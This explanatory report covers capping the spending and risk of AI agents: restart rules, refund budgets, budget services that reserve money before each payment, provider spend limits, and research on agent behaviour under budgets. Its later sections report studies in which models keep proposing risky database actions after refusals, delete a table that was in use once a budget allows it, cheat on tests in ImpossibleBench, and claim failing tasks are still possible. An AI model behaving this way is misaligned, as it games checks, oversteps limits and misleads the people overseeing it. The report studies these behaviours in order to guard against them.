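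The operator could do better still if tasks gave a sign of progress. *Ski Rental with Uniform Stochastic Signals* (Cardas, Perotin and Simon, 2026) considers tasks that each give one signal, which is equally likely to come at any point before the task would be finished. The operator could hand the task over after about a third of the 20 attempts if no signal has come, and otherwise continue to 20. This lowers the worst average ratio to about 1.55. The best rule without random choices reaches 1.48, but it sets no limit on runs where the signal comes very early.

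Real agents may not produce such a useful signal. *Continue or Restart?* (Srinivasan, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied 147,002 recorded runs by coding agents and tried to predict failure from the first part of each run. The predictors had some success telling hard tasks from easy ones. But given one successful and one failed run at the same task, they ranked the successful run higher only about half the time, which is no better than chance. An operator could use such a predictor to choose which tasks to give to people, but not to decide which attempts to abandon.

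The person may also be busy. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models an agent that lacks a piece of information and can either search for it or ask. The best policy is again a threshold, with the agent asking after a set number of failed searches. In one example, while the person is unavailable, an agent that has already asked should keep searching until five searches have failed.

### Starting again from scratch

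An operator can also stop a run and start a new one, which helps when some runs finish quickly and others never finish. Suppose a program has a 1% chance of finishing in one minute and otherwise runs forever. If the operator restarts it every minute until a run finishes, this takes 100 minutes on average.

That limit is easy to choose because the example gives the running times. In 1993, Michael Luby, Alistair Sinclair and David Zuckerman found a sequence of time limits for programs whose running times are unknown:

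1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4, 1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4, 8, …

The operator repeats everything done so far, then adds one run twice as long as the longest. This sequence spends roughly equal total time on short, medium and long runs. If someone who knew the distribution of running times could finish in *T* minutes on average, the sequence takes at most a constant multiple of *T* log *T*. No other method can guarantee a better rate of growth. For the program above, the sequence takes about 315 minutes on average, compared with 100 for someone who knew the right limit.

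*Quickly Avoiding a Random Catastrophe* (Ashur and Har-Peled, 2025) offers simpler methods with a similar guarantee. One is to pick each limit at random, choosing *t* minutes with probability proportional to 1/*t*². The paper also shows that the obvious method, doubling the limit after every failure, can be arbitrarily worse. With doubling, the eighth run of the same program could last 128 minutes, even though a run that hasn't finished in the first minute never will, and the average total time would be infinite.

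These guarantees assume that restarting carries no penalty and that each run is independent of the last, but agents often violate both assumptions. *Why Retrying Fails* (Yang, 2026) examines a coding agent that solved 76.1% of tasks on its first attempt. If attempts were independent, it would have solved 98.6% within three, but it solved 81.2%. Yang's explanation is that the failed attempt stays in the text the model reads and misleads it, so the operator should clear that text before a retry.

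Clearing the text is sensible, but it may help less than Yang's model predicts. The model fits the 81.2% almost perfectly because Yang chose its one free parameter to match that figure. Yang also reports an agent that solved 49.5% of tasks when given five fresh attempts. If the attempts had been independent, the expected figure would have been 86.7%. Some tasks are too hard for the agent even with a clean start.

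In Srinivasan and colleagues' data, letting a run continue solved more tasks at a lower average cost than restarting in 216 of the 224 settings they tried. A restart discards what the agent has learned about the code and leaves less of the budget for the new attempt. *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart*, which they discuss, avoids some of this waste by passing the old run's edits to the new one. In one comparison, that raised the share of tasks solved from 66.6% to 71.8%, while restarting without the edits raised it to 66.8%. The method does not pass on a written summary of the failed run because summaries tended to make the new run repeat the same faulty reasoning. However, *AgentRewind* (2026) found that continuing brought little further benefit once a run was stuck.

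Ski rental and restart sequences limit cost, not harm. The $120 includes the attempts and the person's time, but not the loss of a database that the agent deletes on attempt 12. Restarting can add to the harm, because a new run with no record of an earlier refund may pay it again. If the safety calculation allows six attempts and the cost rule allows 20, the cap should be six. The operator would then pay up to $78 for a job that a seventh attempt might have finished for $21 in total, which is reasonable if an out-of-scope action could be serious.

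### Making the yearly budget last

With fixed caps, five worst-case days of $20,000 each would use up the retailer's yearly refund budget. The retailer could instead limit each day's refunds to 20% of what remains, so every loss lowers the next day's cap.

| Worst days so far | Left with a fixed cap | Left with a 20% cap | Next day's 20% cap, per copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100,000 | $100,000 | $1,000 |
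| 1 | $80,000 | $80,000 | $800 |
| 2 | $60,000 | $64,000 | $640 |
| 3 | $40,000 | $51,200 | $512 |
| 4 | $20,000 | $40,960 | $410 |
| 5 | $0 | $32,768 | $328 |

The proportional rule never spends the whole budget, but it prevents useful work. After four worst days, no copy could pay a $500 refund. After five, the copies could handle only about a third of the refunds on a normal day, and at 30 cents of benefit per dollar, the retailer would lose about $4,000 of benefit a day. The rule also doesn't account for how much of the year is left. With $50,000 left on December 30, it would halve the usual cap, even though the budget could cover two worst days at the full cap before the year ended.

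Either rule depends on knowing how much the retailer has already lost, and some wrongful refunds are discovered only weeks later. The retailer should therefore count suspicious refunds as lost until someone has checked them. It should also lower a fixed cap when the remaining budget is less than one worst day's loss. With $10,000 left, for example, the agents together may pay out no more than $10,000.

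The choice of 20% is arbitrary. The best-known formula for choosing what share of one's money to bet comes from Kelly (1956), *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, which considers a gambler who bets the same fraction every time. Betting everything gives the highest expected winnings, but the gambler eventually goes broke. To make the money grow as fast as possible in the long run, a gambler with a 60% chance of winning an even-money bet should stake 20% of it each time (60% minus 40%).

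Using the formula requires knowing *p*, the probability of a runaway. If a day's cap earns 30 cents on the dollar when all goes well and is lost entirely in a runaway, the same method gives a fraction of 1 − *p* − *p*/0.3. At a *p* of 1%, the retailer should risk 96% of its remaining budget each day. At 10% it should risk 57%, and at 23% almost nothing. The 20% rule would be right only if *p* were about 18.5%, and the retailer has no reason to think it is.

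Investors who distrust their estimates often bet a fixed share of the Kelly fraction, such as half. *Optimal Betting* (2025) describes this as a response to the risk that estimation errors will cause overbetting and ruin. But *Tackling estimation risk in Kelly investing using options* (2025) still treats estimation error as an open problem, and investors need an estimate of the full fraction to calculate half of it.

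Kelly's gambler also reinvests his winnings, whereas the benefits of quick refunds don't increase the amount the retailer's lender allows it to lose. Kelly recognized that his result depends on reinvestment. He concluded that a gambler whose wife lets him bet a dollar a week, but not reinvest his winnings, should bet the whole dollar on whatever has the highest expected return.

The retailer should keep its fixed cap of $1,000 per copy, as long as it stops the agents after a worst day and looks for the cause. Five worst days from the same fault would mean someone had restarted the agents four times without fixing it. A proportional cap is more useful where losses come from many unrelated faults and each takes weeks to investigate.

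### Refilling after a loss

A daily cap normally refills at midnight, so a fault that began just before midnight could use up two days' caps and cost $40,000 in about four minutes. Capping the total refunds paid over the past 24 hours prevents this. Google Cloud (2018) recommends rolling periods for a similar reason. They make the response to a failure depend less on the date when it happens.

Even a rolling cap would let a faulty agent start paying again the next day. The cap should therefore refill automatically only when nothing seems wrong. After a suspected loss, it should stay empty until a named person releases it. The retailer could use these rules:

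1. A duplicate payment, a credible report of fraud, or ten copies reaching their caps within the same hour stops the refill for all 20 copies.
2. A named manager, or a deputy at night, finds the cause and records what has changed before releasing the money. This manager's bonus should not depend on how fast customers get refunds.
3. Only the finance director can add to the yearly budget, and the money must come out of the $100,000 held back for other losses.

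Keeping the agents stopped costs the retailer about $6,000 on a normal day, so a three-day investigation costs nearly as much as another worst day. That is a good reason to have someone ready to investigate. If the cause affects only one kind of refund, the manager can release the other kinds sooner.

Software companies use a comparable rule called an error budget. They set a target, such as 99.9% of requests succeeding, and treat the remaining 0.1% as a budget for failures. In an example from Real Python's *error budget*, a service with a million requests may fail 1,000 of them, so 420 failures use 42% of the budget. Under Google's *Example Error Budget Policy*, a team that exceeds its budget over four weeks must halt changes and new releases, except for urgent problems and security fixes. According to the policy, the halt is meant to let the team concentrate on reliability, not to punish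 it.

When a service exhausts its error budget, engineers stop changing it but keep it running. For an agent that can give away money, the operator has to stop the agent's payments as well. Error budgets also suit services that produce thousands of small failures, while the retailer is mainly worried about a rare large one. In an example from Google Cloud, one outage used 70% of a 30-day budget and, with ordinary errors, pushed the service over its limit. Engineers could still avoid a freeze if they judged that kind of failure rare enough or well enough controlled. The retailer should make an exception only when the failure is well enough controlled, because it cannot estimate how rare a runaway is.

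The halt on changes is still worth copying. Once refund losses reach $50,000, for example, the retailer could refuse new tools, new models and higher caps until it understands the losses. The halt should be short. Google Cloud warns that if developers keep working during a long freeze, unreleased changes pile up and cause a series of faulty releases when the freeze ends.

### What justifies a higher cap

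Six quiet months under a $1,000 daily cap are weaker evidence for raising it to $5,000 than a manager may think. The cap may have stopped a copy of the agent after two $500 refunds when it would otherwise have paid out $60,000, and nobody may have noticed a problem. Fraudsters who didn't bother with $1,000 a day may also find $5,000 worth the effort.

A small cap can also make the worst actions impossible, so a record made under it contains none of them. In Chen's database experiment, runs at the lower budgets were clean, but a slightly larger budget allowed deletions. A larger cap also requires more evidence. To show that runaways are too rare to exhaust the yearly budget, the retailer needs five times as many clean copy-days with a $5,000 cap as with a $1,000 cap.

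Better evidence comes from the payments the cap blocked. They show what the agent would have done with more money, and someone can check them without paying anyone. If all of 300 independent blocked payments were proper refunds, the rule of three puts the share of wrongful ones below about 1%. The evidence is incomplete because an agent may stop after a blocked payment, before attempting the payments that would have followed. So the retailer should also test the agent in a copy of its systems with the higher cap, using damaged records, failed payment confirmations and known fraud attempts.

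None of this evidence means the retailer can afford a larger loss. If each of the 20 copies had a $5,000 cap, one worst day could use the entire yearly budget. The retailer could instead raise the cap on one copy to $2,000 for a month and leave the aggregate limit at $20,000, so the most the group could lose in a day stays the same. The higher cap should expire unless someone renews it.

The operator should return the cap to its starting level after a new model version, new tools or major changes to the instructions, because the old record describes a different agent. Amazon Web Services' guidance *Implement automated cost controls with intelligent cutoffs* calls for a review before an operator upgrades a model, adds an expensive tool or gives an agent more autonomy. That review is about cost, but the operator can check the risk budget at the same time.

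If the model changes every month, a strict reset could keep the cap from ever rising. The operator can delay upgrades where the provider allows it, or replay saved requests with the new model to rebuild part of the record quickly, though replays cover only situations that have come up before. Bhati lists as an open research question how reliability evidence can survive changes to a model and its surrounding software, so a reset is the safer choice for now.

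### Signs that a cap is too tight or too loose

People who plan water supplies or transport under deep uncertainty often decide in advance what would make them change the plan. They choose signposts, which are measures to watch, and a trigger for each, which is the value at which they will act. This is called adaptive planning. It suits risk budgets because a manager who has agreed to a trigger in January will find it harder to explain away in June. The retailer might start with these:

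| Signpost | Trigger | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Proper refunds refused by the cap | More than 10% of their total value in a month | Find out which days and products are responsible |
| Requests to override the cap | Staff approve more than 90% of them | Review the cap, since approval has become routine |
| Highest daily use of the cap | Below half for three months | Lower the cap |
| Refund losses found this year | $50,000 | Halt changes and increases |
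| Model, tools or instructions | Any major change | Return to the starting cap |

A cap may be too tight if it blocks good work or if staff routinely override it. Routine overrides are also a safety problem, because staff who approve nearly everything stop reading the requests. Bhati proposes finding where an agent's limits are wrong by tracking the share of tasks that need clarification, an override or a person to finish them.

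A cap that the agent never comes near is probably too loose. If a copy of the agent has never needed more than $1,000 in a day, a cap of $20,000 adds $19,000 of exposure and allows no extra work. This doesn't apply to a cap of zero on deletions, because the operator hopes the agent will never try to delete anything.

AWS suggests slowing an agent down as it approaches its daily limit and reserving abrupt cutoffs for runaway agents. The retailer could allow each copy six refunds an hour until it has paid out $800, and one an hour after that. On a busy day, this would spread the last $200 over more customers if their refunds were small, but it wouldn't help a customer owed $500.

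The retailer's cap is tight by the first signpost. It blocks nothing on nine days in ten, but demand on busy days and in surges is so high that about 41% of the total value of proper refunds is over the cap. Doubling the cap to $2,000 would only reduce the proper refunds it blocks from an average of $700 to $600 per copy per day, and would double the possible loss from each copy. The retailer would do better to schedule extra staff for busy days and save temporary cap increases for events it can verify, such as a product recall.

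## Enforcing the cap outside the agent

Unlike Knight Capital's limit, the retailer's cap of $1,000 per copy per day must be connected to the software that makes payments. The retailer therefore needs a budget service, a separate program with the only login to the payment system. The agents can then pay a customer only by asking the budget service.

### One refund from request to settlement

Suppose one copy has already paid out $800 today when a customer returns an $80 jacket. The retailer also refunds up to $15 of return postage once the customer sends a receipt.

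1. The agent asks the budget service to refund the jacket and the postage.
2. The budget service works out the most this could cost. It takes the $80 price from the order record, not from the agent, and adds $15 to get $95.
3. It adds the $95 to the $800 already spent and to any money it has set aside for unfinished payments. If the total is $1,000 or less, it sets aside the $95. This step is the reservation.
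4. It sends the $80 with a unique reference number, which lets the payment system recognize and ignore a repeat of the same request.
5. The receipt shows $8 of postage. The budget service pays it, records a true cost of $88 and returns the other $7 to the budget.

If the total in step 3 had been more than $1,000, the budget service would have carried out the safe default and drafted the refund for a person to approve.

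The same steps work for model usage. The software can measure the prompt's length and set a maximum length for the answer. At $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens, a call with 20,000 input tokens and at most 4,000 output tokens can cost no more than 20 cents. In a smaller example from Cycles, an open protocol for agent budgets published by runcycles, a program reserves $0.005 for a model call, the call costs $0.0042, and the difference goes back to the budget.

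The Cycles example also gives the reservation an expiry time of 30 seconds, so that a crashed program cannot tie up money indefinitely. This would be dangerous for refunds, because if a confirmation was slow, the budget service would make the reserved amount available again after the customer had already received it. The retailer should keep each reservation until the payment system confirms that the payment succeeded or failed.

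### Two requests at the same moment

Suppose two purchasing agents share $1,000 and each asks to spend $600 at the same moment. A program that only checks the balance approves both requests, because the first payment hasn't gone through and the balance is still $1,000 when it checks the second. The agents then spend $1,200. If the program instead reserves the money when it approves a request, the first request leaves $400 available and the program refuses the second.

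The program must check each request against the cap and reserve the money for it in one indivisible step. If it checked both requests before reserving money for either, both would still pass. One open-source library on pkg.go.dev does this with a compare-and-set, an operation that changes the total only if nothing else has changed it since the program read it.

The library's documentation describes admitting a request as long as the money spent and reserved has not reached the limit. Read literally, that rule would admit both $600 requests, because only $600 of the $1,000 is committed when the second arrives. The documentation also states that spending cannot exceed the limit if every estimate is an upper bound, but this is true only if the check includes the new request's estimate.

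### Five places to put a cap

| Place | What it can stop | How late its count runs | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own code | The run it belongs to | Often one step | Other runs, and changes the agent makes to the code |
| A gateway that requests pass through | The next request from a user, team or key | Often one request | Requests that take another route |
| The model provider's account | Use of that provider's models | From a short lag to about 10 minutes | Refunds, and spending with other companies |
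| The cloud account | One service or a whole project | Minutes to hours | Refunds, and spending outside that cloud |
| The payment instrument | Any payment made with it | No delay if the balance is prepaid | Deletions, data leaks and badly chosen purchases |

Docker, which makes software for packaging and running programs, offers a cap of the first kind. Docker's *Budget* describes ceilings on the money, tokens or working time a run can use. These ceilings can cover all the agents in the run. The run stops when it crosses a ceiling, but no ceiling is set by default.

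If a cap stops an agent only after it has crossed the limit, the agent can spend much more than the limit allows. *Can Your Agent Outspend Its Limit?* (Bartak, 2026) describes a test at the software company Orbyt Labs in which a one-cent ceiling stopped runs only after their estimated usage had reached about $0.40 and $0.48. The company ran this small test itself, and the figures are estimates of usage under a subscription, not bills. Bartak admits that the company's protocol wrongly called the mechanism a reservation.

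Spending 40 or 48 times the limit is probably less serious than it sounds. If each run overshot by the cost of its last step, it would also have exceeded a $10 ceiling by 40 or 50 cents, or about 5%. But where a single step can be a $500 refund, the retailer cannot accept even one step over the limit.

A gateway is a program that passes requests on to a model or another service, and it can refuse them. Anthropic's *Claude apps gateway spend limits* describes one that caps each developer's daily, weekly or monthly spending. It checks every request, but starts blocking a developer only on the first request after they pass the cap. Anthropic says the gateway counts its own estimate of the cost, not the provider's bill, so an error in its prices would shift the cap.

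### Which provider and cloud limits block

OpenAI's *Spend limits* distinguishes alerts, which send a notification while requests continue, from hard limits, which refuse requests. A customer has to turn on the hard limit for a project or the whole organization, and a small amount of extra usage can still get through while it takes effect. OpenAI also lists a monthly hard limit for a single API key, which could separate one agent's usage from another's.

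Anthropic's *Rate limits* describes monthly spending limits that block further use once reached. The three standard tiers have caps of $500, $1,000 and $200,000, and customers can set lower limits of their own. Large customers on custom terms have no monthly cap. A company can also set separate limits for workspaces within its account, but a limit on the default workspace might not count or stop Claude Managed Agents sessions. The organization's limit does cover them, so a company that runs such agents should set an organization limit too.

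Each Google Cloud spend cap covers one service in one project. Nambi (2026), in *Detect early and enforce firmly with Google Cloud's enhanced cost controls*, introduced the caps as a preview in July and said those on AI services take effect within minutes. PPC Land's *Google finally adds Gemini API spend caps after billing chaos hit devs* reports a delay of about 10 minutes for a related cap on Google's Gemini models. Customers pay for whatever they use during the delay, and Google Cloud suggests setting the cap slightly below the true limit.

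According to InfoQ's *Google Cloud Spend Caps Reach General Availability with API and Monthly Resets* (2026), the released version of the spend caps covers four services, including the Gemini API. In the preview, a block stayed in place until someone lifted it, but the released version resets every month, even if nobody has fixed the faulty agent.

AWS's budget alerts rely on data that updates at most three times a day, according to *How to Cap AWS Spending When AWS Has No Hard Limit*, a December 4, 2026 guide by the consultancy Convective. AWS now has a spend limit that pauses a whole project, but only some customers can use it. In *AWS re:Invent*, Faisal (2026) reports that on December 1 AWS also announced spending limits for Bedrock, its service for running AI models.

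The AWS project limit can itself cause damage. Pausing a project stops everything in it, and AWS permanently deletes the data if the customer takes no action for 90 days. An optional control that acts about four days before the limit can shut down the most expensive resources. If one of them is a custom model with reserved capacity on Bedrock, AWS deletes the model and the customer must retrain it. Operators should check what a limit does to running systems before turning it on.

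| Limit | At the set amount | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI spend alert | Notifies | Never blocks |
| OpenAI hard spend limit | Refuses requests | Slight overshoot |
| Anthropic spend limits | Refuse requests | The default workspace's limit may miss some agent sessions |
| Google Cloud spend cap | Pauses one service in one project | A delay of minutes, at the customer's expense |
| AWS budget alert | Notifies | Data up to several hours old |
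| AWS spend limit | Pauses the whole project | Limited release |

Most of these limits stop spending only after it reaches the set amount, so they are not strictly hard caps. But a cloud service that knows a task's price in advance can check it against the budget first. AWS's *Amazon Braket introduces spending limits feature for quantum processing units* (2025) describes spending limits for rented quantum computers. These limits check each task before it is created and reject any that would exceed the remaining budget.

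### What a delay costs

When a cap takes effect late, an agent can exceed it by at most roughly its rate of spending multiplied by the delay. The accounting agent that ran up $50,000 in under an hour was spending more than $800 a minute, so a 10-minute delay would have let it exceed any limit by over $8,000.

A delayed count is much worse for refunds. At full speed, one copy of the retailer's agent pays out $500 a minute. If the budget service relied on a count that ran 10 minutes late, a copy could exceed its $1,000 cap by $5,000, and all 20 copies together could overspend by $100,000, the retailer's whole yearly budget for refund losses. Lowering the cap by $5,000 to allow for the delay wouldn't work, because the cap would be negative. The retailer therefore has to reserve the money before each payment.

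The model and cloud limits don't count refunds, so they cannot replace the budget service. They are still worth turning on, because a runaway agent can also incur a large bill for model usage.

### Limits carried by the payment itself

An operator can also limit how much money an agent can access. Fireblocks' *x402 agent spending controls*, a guide from a digital wallet provider, recommends giving each agent a wallet that holds only its working budget. The agent then can't spend more than the balance, even if an attacker takes it over. The retailer could pay refunds from an account that holds $20,000, with no overdraft and without the automatic refill that Jenkins's prepaid tokens had.

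Payment companies can attach a limit to the permission to pay. In a system that Stripe and Cloudflare launched in April 2026, an agent can buy internet services without handling a card number. According to the announcement, as quoted by sysdesign-wiki, Stripe sends the seller a payment token and by default limits the agent to $100 a month with each provider. An agent that bought from 30 providers could therefore spend $3,000 a month unless something else capped the total.

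Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) uses mandates, which are digitally signed records of what a user has authorized an agent to buy. A valid signature shows that someone with the right key approved the terms and that nobody has changed them since. It doesn't show that the agent chose the right product, that the price was fair or that the seller will deliver. A $500 limit, for example, wouldn't stop a fake shop from tricking the agent into paying $480.

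A signature also doesn't show how much of a permission has already been spent. If two sellers each accept the same $500 permission without checking a shared record, the agent can spend $1,000. As with the two $600 requests, the solution is a single record that every payment must update.

### Counting a whole run in one place

Microsoft ran into this problem while building TokenOps, an open-source program that limits the model costs of agent runs. Its test system had a research agent that passed its findings to a summarizing agent. Each agent kept its own count of spending, so a $2 budget for the run allowed them to spend $4 together, and every test passed. Microsoft fixed this by giving each run an identifier and recording all of the run's costs in one shared ledger.

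Microsoft argues that ordinary gateways have the same weakness because they count usage by user, team or key. A run may use several keys or providers, and several runs may share one key. A gateway can cap a long loop if all the loop's requests use the same key, but it can't attribute the cost to a particular run.

TokenOps tries to redirect a run before stopping it. At about 80% of the budget, it switches to a cheaper model and prompts the agent to answer with what it has. If the next call might exceed the remaining budget, it lowers the limit on answer length or stops the run. After stopping a run, it blocks every later call until a person resumes the run.

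Microsoft tested TokenOps in 27 trials, using scenarios based on two existing agent programs. The average cost of a run fell 78.9%, from $0.068 to $0.014, and the number of runs that finished within the cap rose from 18 to 26. These results are encouraging, but Microsoft compared TokenOps only with runs that had no limits, so the trials don't show that it beats a simple cap. Runs without limits also counted as failures if they completed the task but exceeded the cap, so some of the improvement was automatic. Microsoft acknowledges that the program cannot determine whether an answer is correct.

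By default, TokenOps reads a local copy of the run's spending and updates the shared ledger just after each call. This is fast, but agents working at the same time can rely on the same old figure. A stricter setting reads the shared ledger before every call, which adds a short delay. An operator who needs a hard cap should use the stricter setting.

### Limits that nothing enforced

A company may also want to know the most a run could cost before starting it. *Bounded Loops* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) shows how to calculate the maximum number of attempts from a run's settings. The paper divides a job into steps. In each step, an agent makes attempts, and a separate program that the agent cannot alter decides whether the result passes. If a step fails, the system can send work back to an earlier one. Each such "repair" gives the repeated steps a new set of attempts.

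If step *i* allows *mᵢ* attempts and the whole run allows *R* repairs, the total number of attempts is at most

(*R* + 1) × (*m*₁ + *m*₂ + … ).

A job whose three steps allow 3, 3 and 4 attempts can take at most 10 attempts per run, or 30 across the initial run and two repairs. If no attempt can cost more than $2, the job can cost at most $60, or $20 without repairs.

Operators set a limit on attempts for each step, but the limit on repairs has to cover the whole run. If each step had its own repair allowance, and a repair also restored the allowances of the steps it repeats, two steps could keep sending work back to each other forever. The system must also store the repair count where a restart cannot erase it. In a test of a version that kept the count only in memory, the run never ended.

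Bhardwaj and colleagues tested the simpler limit on a single step with a program that fixed one faulty record per attempt. With a limit of ten attempts, the program used the predicted number on all nine workloads, which contained from one to 16 faulty records. This test checks the controller's arithmetic but does not show how real agents behave.

The paper's most useful finding is that nothing enforced six of the limits stated in its own system or text. One was a time limit that appeared in the settings of all 69 jobs in the catalogue. The software validated, displayed and recorded this limit, but compared it with the clock only between attempts. One job with a 120-second limit ran a single attempt for over 300 seconds, until an unrelated default setting stopped it.

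Because the time limits weren't enforced, nobody noticed that many were also too short. Sixty-five of the jobs allowed 60 seconds for ten attempts, or six seconds each, but real coding agents took a median of 48 seconds per attempt. The problem didn't show up in testing because the tests used a demonstration program that finished in 0.4 seconds. At least a quarter of the real agents' attempts took longer than 60 seconds, so enforcing the limit would have stopped many real runs during their first attempt. An operator who starts enforcing a neglected limit should expect some of its values to be wrong.

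Even the repaired limit covers only the agent's working time. The final check can run past it and by default may take as long as the limit itself, so a job with a 60-second limit could last 120 seconds. The check is exempt because cutting it short would leave the operator with no verdict.

They also reserve part of the time limit so that an agent can write down what it has done before it stops. *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution* (Tripathi, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar provision for money. It treats spending the whole budget without saving any output as a failure, and directs the agent to save a draft or partial result as the money runs down. If a run has $10, an operator could reserve the last $1 for this, as long as the $1 is part of the $10 and not added to it.

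### Acceptance tests

Bhardwaj and colleagues recommend asking, for each limit, which test would fail if someone deleted its enforcement. If no test would fail, the limit is only a label. The retailer can start with these tests, add others for the remaining failures, and run them all in a copy of its systems that moves no real money.

| Test | What to do | Result that passes |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the check | Remove the budget check and run the usual software tests | At least one test fails |
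| Race two requests | Leave $500 in the budget and request two $500 refunds at once | Exactly one customer gets paid |
| Delay the meter | Hold back payment confirmations for 10 minutes while one copy requests refunds at full speed | The copy stops at $1,000 |
| Restart mid-run | Stop the budget service just after it sends a payment, then restart it | The reservation remains, and the customer gets paid only once |
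| Hide the price | Make the order record unavailable | The budget service refuses the refund |

The retailer should run the race-condition test several hundred times, because two requests collide only when the timing is right. It should also send the two requests through different copies when only $500 of the $20,000 aggregate limit remains, because the shared count may be wrong even if each copy's own count is correct.

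The retailer should also test limits that other companies enforce. A customer reported in the OpenAI forum thread *Project limits not being respected* that project limits which used to block requests now only sent notifications, and that OpenAI support had confirmed the documentation was wrong. An operator reading the settings page at the time would have believed that the cap worked. OpenAI now offers hard limits again. To test a limit, the retailer can set a very low one on a test project, send requests until they fail, and compare the final bill with the limit. It should repeat the test every few months and whenever the provider changes its billing settings.

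## How agents behave when a budget binds

The retailer's budget service blocks any payment that would exceed the cap, whether or not the agent cooperates. An agent that could forecast a task's cost and drop tasks it couldn't finish would still save money, and would seldom reach its cap. Researchers have recently tested both abilities, mostly with budgets for model usage.

### Forecasting the cost of a task

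Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *BAGEN*, tested GPT-5.2 Instant, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3-235B on four kinds of task. The models solved box-pushing puzzles, searched documents to answer questions, fixed faults in real software, and ran a simulated warehouse business with limits on money, time and storage space. The test had two stages:

1. The model did the task without a budget while software logged the cost of each turn.
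2. The researchers replayed the log up to each turn except the last, told the same model how much it had used and what limit applied, and asked for a range for the remaining cost. The model could answer "impossible" instead.

Separating the stages kept the resources used for forecasting out of the task's total. It also means the test measures how well models forecast, which may not match how they act when a real budget is running out.

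The forecasts were poor. On successful runs, the best result was Gemini's on the warehouse task, where its predicted range contained the true remaining cost about half the time. Qwen's ranges for the search task never contained the true cost. In all 20 combinations of model and task, forecasts were more often too low than too high. A model's success at a task was a poor predictor of how well it forecast the cost. Opus answered the most search questions correctly (75.8%), but its ranges contained the true cost 23.1% of the time, compared with 36.5% for Sonnet.

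Simple extrapolation often forecast warehouse spending about as well as the models did. If the first 4 of 12 turns cost $6,000, extrapolation gives $12,000 for the remaining 8. The models did better at forecasting storage space.

In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), a partly overlapping team, asked models to forecast their usage before starting a coding task. The forecasts correlated with actual usage at 0.39 at most, and were again too low. Some of this error is unavoidable, because usage isn't fixed when the task begins. It differed by up to 30 times between runs of the same task, although the most expensive of four runs by one model typically cost about twice as much as the cheapest.

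### Recognizing a failing run

Models were also slow to detect that they were failing. In the failed runs that Lin and colleagues studied, models still judged the task possible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget, and that share fell sharply only in the last fifth of the run. Bai and colleagues found that models used more tokens on the 100 tasks that every model failed than on the 230 that every model solved. The difference was under 500,000 tokens for GPT-5 but about 2 million for Kimi-K2.

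Even so, Lin and colleagues calculated that stopping each run at its first "impossible" answer would have saved 28% to 64% of the tokens used in failed runs and lowered the overall success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points.

| Model | Failed runs stopped early | Tokens saved on failed runs | Wrong "impossible" answers, as a share of estimates on successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 58% | 64% | 6.6% |
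| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56% | 56% | 2.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 55% | 50% | 3.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 46% | 39% | 4.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 37% | 28% | 2.2% |

The savings were largest on the warehouse and software tasks and close to zero on the search task, where runs were short. The warehouse savings are partly artificial, because the researchers chose targets and limits after the runs so that half would count as failures. An operator couldn't rely on this rule alone, because between 42% and 63% of failed runs never produced an "impossible" answer, and only a limit outside the agent would have ended them early.

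An agent's answer that a task is "impossible" is more informative than an answer that it is "possible". Models answered "impossible" several times as often on failed runs as on successful ones. They answered "possible" in 93% to 98% of estimates on successful runs, but also in more than 70% of estimates on failed runs that had used 60% of the budget. If a run at that stage had an even chance of success, a "possible" answer would raise the chance to about 58% at most. A manager should therefore give little weight to an agent's assurance that it needs only a bit more money to finish.

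Training helps with part of the problem. After fine-tuning on the puzzle task, a small Qwen model's accuracy at judging whether it could finish rose from 25.5% to about 90%. Its cost ranges improved less, and even after further training they contained the true cost only 47% of the time. Trained models kept only 17% to 36% of their score on a different kind of task, so an operator would probably have to train an estimator on records of its own tasks.

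### What agents do after a refusal

Chen measured what models do when a budget blocks them. GPT-4.1-mini, DeepSeek-V3.1 and GPT-5.4-mini each worked on a real database, while separate software checked every action against the same limit. One task was to retire a table that looked unused but wasn't, and the other was to clean up rows marked as out of date. A budget of 500 was too small to allow the risky action in either task.

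Chen defined persistence as the number of further risky actions a model proposes after its first refusal in a run. The averages over five runs were:

| Model | Retiring the table | Cleaning up rows |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 1.0 | 2.4 |

The most persistent model on one task was the least persistent on the other, so an operator can't pick a model that generally accepts refusals. With only five runs per cell, even these rankings are uncertain. The measure also counts a sensible smaller proposal the same as a repeat of the refused one.

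The limit prevented the loss in all 30 runs, no matter how persistent the model was. The models' behavior affected the outcome only when Chen raised the budget to 6,500, enough to delete the table. Both GPT models then deleted it in all five runs, and DeepSeek did so in two.

Persistence still has drawbacks. A refused proposal uses none of the budget, so the agent can keep proposing actions until something else ends the run, and each proposal is another chance for the software to misclassify a dangerous action as harmless. Persistence also creates work for people: in a version where refusals went to a person, the table task produced 1.8 to 3.0 requests per run. If each of the retailer's 20 copies had one such run a day, its staff would receive 36 to 60 requests a day. Combining repeated requests about the same order into one would help keep staff from approving them by habit.

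### Why a budget needs a permitted way to stop

An agent that has run out of budget may have no approved way to complete its task. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, studied agents in a similar position. They took 349 real software-repair tasks and changed their tests so that no honest solution could pass. In Conflicting-SWEbench, one version of the benchmark, they added a test that contradicted an existing one. They told models to follow the written task description and leave the tests alone, so any pass meant the model had cheated.

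The researchers also told the models to stop and explain if the tests were flawed, but the software kept reporting failed tests and prompting them to submit again. The researchers then let models end the run by outputting a set phrase that requested human intervention. This cut GPT-5's cheating from 54% to 9%, as mentioned earlier, and cut that of OpenAI's o3 from 49% to 12%. The change reduced cheating much less in Claude Opus 4.1, and it slightly lowered performance on ordinary tasks.

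These are 2025 models, and their tasks involved contradictory tests rather than exhausted budgets, so the effect could be much larger or smaller for a refund agent.

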